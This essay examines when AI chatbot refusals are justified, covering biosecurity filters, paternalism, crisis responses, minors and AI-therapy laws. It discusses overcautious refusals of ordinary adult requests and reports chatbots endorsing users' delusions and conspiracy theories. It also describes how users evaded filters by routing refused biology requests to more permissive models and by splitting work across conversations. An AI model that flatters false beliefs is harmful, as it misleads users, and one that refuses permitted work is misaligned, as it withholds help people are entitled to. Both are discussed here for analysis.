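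The report also describes five cases in detail. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists involved intended harm, and none of them used Fable 5. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research, on the virus family that includes smallpox, aimed to show that deleting a particular gene makes a virus less harmful.

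These cases show that scientists doing sensitive research want the models' help and that it can save them time, but not that a model brought anybody closer to a weapon. Anthropic itself says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### Telling users apart

Dual-use requests rarely reveal the user's intent. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter can't determine from a question about such a venom what the user will do with the answer.

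Anthropic's investigators had much more information than a filter has. They still could not determine whether the research was legitimate, so the company erred on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Even the scientists doing such research may not know whether it is legitimate. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

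When dangerous users are rare, even an accurate test can flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 99% of dangerous users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag about 10 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones, so restricting everyone it flags would restrict about a thousand harmless users for every dangerous one.

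A developer can learn more by checking who its users are. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such checks make it harder to use a false name, but a genuine scientist at a legitimate institution may still be working on a weapon.

These restrictions can also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with their intentions. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. A harmless scientist in one of those countries would also have to get around the ban to use Claude, even though doing so looks suspicious.

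### Milder measures

Mill had no objection to warning labels on poisons, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for a legitimate purpose. He preferred a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the seller might also require a witness. These rules would make it harder for a murderer to escape detection while still letting honest buyers get poison easily.

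Verified access resembles the certificate and has the same drawback, since it could exclude the retired toxicologist who belongs to no institution. The closest equivalent to Mill's register is answering more questions but keeping records of them. This intrudes on privacy and deters only people who expect to be caught. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days and later used accounts under new identities. A register is also less useful against a pandemic than against a single poisoning, because finding the culprit afterwards would not stop the disease.

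A developer can also use a narrower filter. With Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic blocked only certain tasks related to weapons. It considered this insufficient for Fable 5, but the August update showed that a milder measure was possible for patients and students. It is unclear whether one exists for virologists.

A chatbot could also answer only the part of a question that it considers safe and say what it has left out. Suppose a nursing student asks how a dangerous virus damages the lungs and how laboratories grow it. The chatbot could explain the damage, the symptoms and the treatment, but decline to give the laboratory procedure. Unlike a full refusal, this would give the student what she needs for her exam.

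The novice trial offers a little support for withholding step-by-step instructions while still giving general explanations. Participants were able to get such instructions for growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, so withholding them might remove much of the help for novices. But the researchers did not test partial answers, and a skilled attacker might need only a general explanation.

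Partial answers would help the virologist much less, because the missing part may be exactly what she needs. They may also be less safe than they look, because someone could collect them from several chatbots and piece them together. Some people whom Anthropic caught developing conventional weapons had used a similar tactic, splitting their work across many conversations so that no single one revealed the purpose.

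### A break-even calculation

Even if no milder measure would work, the protection may not justify the freedom users lose. The calculation below shows what a developer would need to know to judge this. Its numbers are invented, except for two multipliers taken from the novice trial.

Suppose that loosening a biology filter for everybody would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. Someone makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every ten years on average, and a successful attack would kill 10 million people. The expected number of extra deaths per year is then

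a × s × (m − 1) × D

where a is the number of attempts per year (0.1), s is the chance that an attempt succeeds under the present filter, m is the number by which loosening the filter multiplies that chance, and D is the number of deaths (10 million).

Loosening breaks even when this equals 1,000. With these numbers, that happens if loosening raises an attempt's chance of success by one in a thousand. The table shows the extra deaths for three values of s, using the trial's estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 and the top of its plausible range, 2.62.

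| Chance of success under the present filter | Extra deaths a year if m = 1.42 | Extra deaths a year if m = 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 42 | 162 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 420 | 1,620 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,200 | 16,200 |

If an attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, loosening the filter prevents more deaths than it causes under either multiplier. If the chance is 1 in 100, it causes more deaths than it prevents. Between those two values, the net effect depends on how much the model helps.

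Serious attempts are too rare for anyone to measure directly how likely one is to succeed. The multipliers are also only stand-ins, because the trial compared AI with the internet, not a loosened filter with a strict one. Expert guesses may be far off. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. If experts can be this wrong about a laboratory exercise, a developer can't expect them to distinguish reliably between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack.

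The calculation is still useful for comparing policies. Suppose the developer loosened the filter only for verified biologists, and this saved 800 lives instead of 1,000 but created a twentieth of the extra risk. With a 1 in 100 chance of success and a multiplier of 1.42, the expected extra deaths would fall from 4,200 to 210. Loosening the filter would then be worthwhile for verified biologists but not for everybody.

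### When the answer is available elsewhere

Users and attackers can both look for substitutes. If a library book gives the same answer as a chatbot, a refusal delays honest users and attackers by about the length of a short trip. If no other source is nearly as good, a refusal may prevent a great deal of harm, but honest users may also lose a great deal.

This makes it hard for a developer to argue that its filter is very protective and also does users almost no harm. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, an honest virologist can't get them elsewhere either, and being sent to a weaker model is a serious loss for her. By contrast, open-weight models gave a specialist good answers to the saponin question for a few cents, so refusing it barely set him back and probably did little to prevent harm.

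Refusals affect honest users and attackers unequally when the two groups have different alternatives. A patient who doesn't know about open-weight models may be stuck after a refusal, while a skilled attacker switches to one in minutes. That refusal deprives the patient of a lot and does little to prevent harm. But a virologist at a large institute can ask her colleagues for a procedure, while someone planning an attack alone can't safely ask anybody, so a refusal might barely hinder her and still stop the attacker.

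The covert platform for virologists shows how easily determined people can switch models. Its developer built a system that automatically sent biology requests to more permissive models from other companies when Claude was likely to refuse them. Law-abiding researchers might not use such a service, so Anthropic's filter could restrict them more than the people who evade it. But if the other models are worse at biology, the filter still reduces the help that evaders get.

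If every developer answered any question that its competitors answer, one permissive company could undo everyone else's precautions. Refusals would prevent more harm if all developers restricted the same abilities, but honest users could then no longer turn to a competitor's model. Verified access therefore becomes more necessary when companies agree to restrict a subject.

### Many small losses and one catastrophe

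The break-even calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose a filter takes ten minutes a year from each of 100 million users. Together they lose about 1,900 years, as much as 48 people would lose if each died 40 years early. By simple addition, preventing 40 such deaths a year would not justify the filter. Many people would say it obviously would, because losing ten minutes doesn't make anyone's life noticeably worse.

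Basic thresholds explain this reaction. Nearly everyone who loses ten minutes stays above every minimum, while death puts a person below all of them. If keeping people above their thresholds comes first, no number of trivial losses can outweigh a death. But this rule is hard to apply when a death is only possible. If even the smallest chance of a death outweighed every inconvenience, we would have to ban cars. And when a filter delays a cure, patients who would otherwise have lived may die. People then fall below their thresholds with or without the filter, so we still have to compare how many do in each case.

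Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, and he bases this priority on the value of autonomy. He uses it to defend American health and safety rules that require more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend. His view would favour a strict AI filter even when an unweighted sum of harms and benefits slightly favours loosening it. If a death caused by misuse counted five times as much as a life saved by faster research, the break-even point in the example would fall from 1,000 extra deaths a year to 200.

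How much this helps the developer depends on which losses count as harms rather than missing benefits. Slower progress towards a new drug looks like a missing benefit. An injury to a patient whose doctor had come to rely on a model and lost access to it overnight is harder to classify.

We could also compare individuals one at a time and try to avoid the largest loss any one person would suffer. At the break-even point, loosening the filter causes 1,000 expected deaths a year among about 8 billion people, so each person's risk of death rises by about one in 8 million a year. A virologist who will lose her career if the filter stays seems to have a much stronger complaint than anyone facing so small a risk.

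But if the attack happens, 10 million people will die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than the virologist does. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such policies by the risk each person faces beforehand or by what people actually suffer. The first approach favours the virologist and the second favours the potential victims, although patients who die waiting for a cure then have equally strong complaints on the virologist's side.

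## Restrictions that protect the user

Suppose a healthy man asks a chatbot how to fast for three days, and it declines because fasting can be dangerous. Nobody else is at risk, so the harm principle gives the developer no reason to refuse him. The refusal is paternalistic, meaning it limits his choices for his own good.

The developer could have had other reasons for refusing. It might worry that a few people would use the advice to starve someone in their care, in which case it is protecting others. Or it might fear a lawsuit from a customer who collapsed. The refusal looks the same from outside, but the developer would have to defend each reason differently. If it would start answering once a new law shielded it from lawsuits, it was protecting itself. That may be a sensible business decision, but the developer can't justify it by saying that the user is better off.

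A refusal is also milder than force, since the man can still fast. But it fits the definition of paternalism in London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence*, where someone acts paternalistically when she replaces another person's options with the ones she thinks best for him.

### The wrong train

London and Heidari adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train, but he is so absorbed in the conversation that he says goodbye and steps onto the downtown one. His friend grabs his hand and drags him off. He is annoyed until she tells him it was the wrong train.

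Most people would say she did the right thing. London and Heidari think such an act is justified if it meets four conditions, the first three of which come from Goldman:

1. She knows what he would choose if he were well informed and had thought about it.
2. He is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
3. She can't tell him this fact in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The burden she puts on him does not outweigh the risk she saves him from.

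She would have gone too far if she had injured him or stopped the whole train. London and Heidari expect justified paternalism to be rare, partly because people often misjudge what others value. For example, a worried son may buy his mother a monitoring system when she would rather have privacy than safety.

A chatbot has even less information than the son, since it may have seen only one message. But the requirement that there was no chance to inform the person is a bigger obstacle. The friend on the platform had to pull because the doors were about to close. A chatbot's user is already reading its reply, so the chatbot could use the same space as a refusal to warn him that fasting is dangerous for people who take insulin.

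Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him decide. He made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

Suppose 1,000 adults ask a chatbot for advice on fasting, and 50 of them don't know that a medicine they take makes it dangerous. If the chatbot refuses, all 1,000 go without advice. If it answers with a warning that names the medicines, it gives the 50 the fact they were missing, and the other 950 still get their advice. If 10 of the 50 skim past the warning, a refusal might have protected them, but only if they then gave up on fasting rather than doing it without advice. The chatbot could reach some of those 10 by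 asking what medicines they take before it answers.

A refusal meant to protect a competent adult from their own ignorance will nearly always fail London and Heidari's test. The exceptions are cases where the person can't understand a warning, and perhaps cases where an AI agent acts faster than anyone can read one, though even an agent can usually stop and ask before it sends money or deletes files.

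*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of 305 people and 23 everyday situations in which an AI assistant might step in. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, the milder kind of interference, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. They did not always see such actions as reducing their autonomy, however, so their sense of being in control may be a poor guide to whether they are. The study was about assistants that do too much, not chatbots that refuse, and accepting a nudge doesn't prove that it was justified.

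### A headache, a cliff and a bet

The conditions work well for ordinary medical questions. Suppose a woman with a migraine asks whether she can take her next tablet two hours early. The chatbot can give the usual limit, name the illnesses that lower it and suggest that she check the packet. Since it can inform her, there is no paternalistic case for refusing.

The developer has a better argument if the chatbot's answer might be wrong. If the model usually gets such questions wrong, declining isn't paternalism, because it has no useful answer to withhold. If it is usually right, she needs to know that it is sometimes wrong, and the chatbot can tell her that. But a standard disclaimer at the bottom may not inform anybody, since participants in the experiment with 599 people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Asking her to compare the answer with the packet would probably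 work better.

A climber who goes up cliffs alone without a rope might ask which of two routes has looser rock. She knows the danger, so London and Heidari would call a refusal unjustified paternalism. Refusing could also make her less safe, since she may climb anyway and pick the worse route. London and Heidari accept that society can reasonably prohibit some extremely dangerous activities, but they think a prohibition meant for the participants' own good has to meet the same four conditions. It is hard to see how a prohibition could meet them for someone who has climbed for twenty years. The danger to people who would have to rescue her is a separate reason, based on harm to others.

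Some people want a system to refuse them. London and Heidari describe software that stops its owner from sending messages while drunk, using simple maths problems to test whether he is sober. They also suggest that older people could install a system that disconnects scam calls or blocks gift card purchases after a suspicious message. In both cases, the person sets the limit in advance to guard against behaviour he can foresee.

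A chatbot could offer the same service. Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling tells it on Sunday to refuse all betting questions for a month. On Friday he asks for odds, and it refuses. He has told it what he wants on reflection, and the limit is narrow and temporary.

London and Heidari treat such cases as justified paternalism, but they don't fit the four conditions well. The gambler isn't missing any fact on Friday, and the chatbot could easily remind him of what he said. His earlier consent justifies the refusal better than ignorance does. He may also have genuinely changed his mind, so the chatbot should let him lift the limit, perhaps after a day's delay to give him time to think. The delay won't stop him from opening another chatbot.

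### Refusals in a crisis

The hardest case is a man who tells a chatbot that he wants to end his life and asks it for a method. Refusing seems clearly right. Suicidal crises often pass, so even someone who doesn't know him can reasonably guess that he would later be glad to have lived. The burden of the refusal on him is small compared with the risk of death.

It is less clear that he is ignorant of a fact. The chatbot can tell him that he will probably feel different in a week, but he may be unable to believe it. For people who can't make decisions for themselves, London and Heidari point to a legal standard called substituted judgment, under which someone else should decide as the person would, given the goals and values he has expressed. A man in an acute crisis may be unable to make his own decisions for a few hours, and Mill's exception for people too agitated to think would cover him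 too.

All of this supports withholding the method. It doesn't support ending the conversation, which may take away the only company he has that night.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can itself harm a distressed user. They describe people who have confided in a chatbot and then suddenly get a scripted message and a hotline number. These users may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. They compare this with therapy, where professional ethics forbids dropping a patient without preparation.

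Ni and Yang cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that would be about a million people a week.

The evidence that refusals harm these people is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It is a viewpoint with no new data. Its main illustration is one anonymous post on the social network RedNote, whose author felt the chatbot had given "100% unconditional empathy" before a safety warning interrupted. The mechanism is plausible, but a single post can't establish the effect or show how often it happens or how long the distress lasts.

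Ni and Yang propose that chatbots replace the sudden stop with a gradual one. The chatbot would explain its limits before a crisis arises. During a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's distress and say plainly that a safety rule applies, and that the rule is about the chatbot's design, not about the user. It would then offer two to four safe choices, such as a calming exercise, help with a message to someone they trust, or a plan for calling a helpline.

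This would preserve more of his options than a bare refusal, and it costs the developer little. But a warmer chatbot might keep a person in danger talking to software when he needs a human being. Ni and Yang's sample script ends by inviting him back, promising that "we can keep building on what's working for you". That invitation could make matters worse for somebody who already relies on a chatbot instead of other people. Ni and Yang have not tested the proposal, and a trial would need to measure whether people reach human help sooner, as well as how they feel about the conversation.

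### Minors

London and Heidari's conditions concern competent adults. A thirteen-year-old may understand a warning and still be bad at judging what she will want at thirty, so telling her the facts is not always enough. Most people accept that parents and schools may limit her choices now so that she has more choices later.

Legislators have started to restrict chatbots to protect children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a state law in October that defines a dozen unsafe features and prohibits companion chatbots from using them with anyone under 18. From 1 January 2027, the state attorney general can sue developers who break the law, and the penalties include shutting the chatbot down. California passed a law in September that requires developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent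 audit.

Banning a chatbot from manipulating a teenager takes very little from her. It can no longer flatter or pressure her, but she can still ask it about chemistry. Banning whole subjects takes away more. A sixteen-year-old who wants to know about contraception, or whether what happens in her home counts as abuse, may have fewer alternatives than an adult, because the obvious people to ask are her parents.

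ChatGPT's version for teenagers has both kinds of protection. OpenAI says that it reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex, and that ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). How much this restricts teenagers depends on what "reduces exposure" means in practice. A girl who thinks her friend has an eating disorder needs information about the illness, which is not the same as tips for losing weight.

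These limits affect some adults too. OpenAI uses a tool to predict users' ages. Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it puts people in the more protective version when it isn't confident of their age. Suppose a service has 900 adult users and 100 teenagers, and its tool can't reliably estimate the ages of a tenth of the adults. Then 90 adults get the teenagers' version, nearly as many as the teenagers it was made for. For them, the restriction is paternalism towards adults, and London and Heidari's conditions apply in full. The developer could let them prove their age, but they would have to give up some privacy.

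### Laws against AI therapy

Some governments restrict adults as well. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the patient's written consent before using it with recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

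*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois. California nearly joined them with a bill by state senator Steve Padilla that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

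The Illinois law restricts suppliers, but its stated purpose is to protect people who seek therapy. That is paternalistic toward an adult who knowingly prefers an AI therapist. The obvious objection is that the state could instead require every AI therapy product to carry a notice that it isn't a licensed therapist and may give bad advice.

A defender of the law could reasonably reply that a patient learns from a notice who is treating her but not whether the treatment is any good, and that she may be in no state to judge. Human therapists are licensed for the same reason. The case for restriction is stronger here than with the migraine tablets, where a chatbot could simply give the missing fact.

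But the Act makes no provision for an AI therapist that has performed well in trials. If the worry is that patients can't judge quality, a regulator could approve the products that work, as it does with medicines. The Act also exempts religious counselling and peer support, so a woman who can't afford a therapist may seek help for depression from a volunteer with no clinical training but not from a product designed to treat it. Legislators said they wanted to respect community and faith-based support, which is a reasonable aim, but it means that her safety was not their only concern.

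How much she loses depends on what general chatbots will still do. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health and exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It is unclear whether the definition or the exemption covers a chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce, so a company that wants to avoid fines may refuse more than the law requires.

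### When answering does the damage

So far, we have assumed that an answer adds to a person's options. Critics of AI companies say that chatbots often leave users worse off by doing too much of what they ask.

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends about personal matters, Levy reports. Florida had sued in June, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes its claim that users "have lost critical thinking skills".

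OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. The states' claims are allegations, and a lawsuit naturally describes the worst conversations, so the claims can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense when she comes to believe false things about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically her own, or acts against her own values. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for each form of disempowerment.

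Of the three forms, severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". At the same rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like these. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three forms, compared with less than 1% for software development.

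Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others sent a partner a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. One summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". Signs of actual harm from false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual harm from actions appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

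These numbers are approximate. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" counts as close enough to "mild". The study also covers only one company's product, and two of its four authors work there.

Its findings about user ratings support Sen's distrust of satisfaction. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had actually adopted false beliefs, since a person who doesn't know that a chatbot has misled her has no reason to complain. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had made judgements or taken actions that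 went against their own values.

This harm may not always count as a loss of capability. Sharma and colleagues say their concept concerns what happens to people, not their underlying capacities. The man who sent Claude's message could still have written his own, so his capability set may have been intact even though he chose badly from it. But a woman who becomes convinced that her sister is spying on her can no longer turn to her sister for help, at least not in any way she would see as an option. If she relied on that help, the chatbot has taken more from her by agreeing with her suspicion than most refusals would.

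Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. The remedy for that is an honest answer, so it doesn't follow that chatbots should refuse more. The woman loses no help she was entitled to when a chatbot tells her that a missed phone call proves nothing. This answer also avoids the objection to paternalism, because it gives her information and leaves the decision to her.

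Requests for scripts are harder. Some users asked Claude what to write at every step of a romance and when to send it. A shy man might have good reasons to want this, and refusing him would be paternalistic if he had thought about it. A chatbot could ask him once what he would like to say in his own words, then help with whichever version he prefers. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as bad in itself, and they accept that their results might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But for people in acute crisis, they put immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

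### Is the capability approach paternalistic?

Many paternalistic refusals are wrong under the capability approach, but critics say the approach is itself paternalistic. A monk who has renounced property and politics, for example, might question Nussbaum's authority to list what every decent life needs.

Nussbaum argues that a government should secure capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them. A monk must be able to vote and own property, but nobody should make him do either. Children are an exception, because making them go to school protects the capabilities they will have as adults.

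Applied to AI, the reply usefully distinguishes giving users a capability from making them use it. A developer that follows it would make sure its chatbot can explain contraception, but a user whose religion forbids contraception would not have to ask about it. The developer would misuse the list if it refused to discuss fasting on the grounds that health is a central capability. That refusal would impose a functioning, being well fed, on a man who is able to eat well but has chosen to fast for three days.

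This reply has limits, because a list influences which losses get attention even if it forces nothing on anyone. If a developer checks its refusals against Nussbaum's headings and fixes those on health questions first, a man who cares most about an obscure card game has to wait longer for help with it. London and Heidari reduce this problem by also protecting whatever a person values most, whether or not it is on a list.

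The approach assumes that having options is good for people, and someone who wants a religious teacher to make all her decisions may disagree. Nussbaum would let her follow the teacher as long as she could leave. For her to be able to leave, others may have to do things she would not have asked for, such as making sure that her chatbot will still answer questions about life outside the community. That seems a small imposition, since she doesn't have to ask those questions, but it rests on a view about what matters in life.

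Another difficulty is who applies the list. Nussbaum addresses her theory to governments, but in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns argues that the capability approach should guide other agents too. That makes sense for AI companies because they affect many people's options, but users can't vote a company out as citizens can a government. Robeyns also mentions proposals to start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when choosing capabilities for public policy. Governments have publicly endorsed that document, so a company that started there would at least not be inventing its own account of a good life.

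So the charge has some force, but it applies much more strongly to a list that a company uses to decide what people should want than to one that sets a minimum for what they must be able to do.

### What the developers' own rules say

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that users have a right to make decisions about matters within their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection.

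The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, take a similar position. The model should push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but respect the user's final decision. It must not encourage or help with self-harm.

Both companies therefore judge what is good for a user largely by the user's own considered values, much as London and Heidari do. Under either document, a model should help the climber choose her route, perhaps after a brief comment about the rope. The documents differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic describes weighing a user's autonomy against their welfare and usually favoring autonomy, which leaves Claude some room to overrule a competent adult. OpenAI puts more stress on the user making the final decision but sets fixed limits around it.

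Neither document guarantees that a user will get an answer. A separate filter may block the request before the model can apply these principles, and a business that builds a product on the model can limit what the model will discuss. Researchers could test how closely the models follow the rules by sending them requests like the climber's, in which an informed adult risks only her own safety, and counting how often the models help, warn or refuse.
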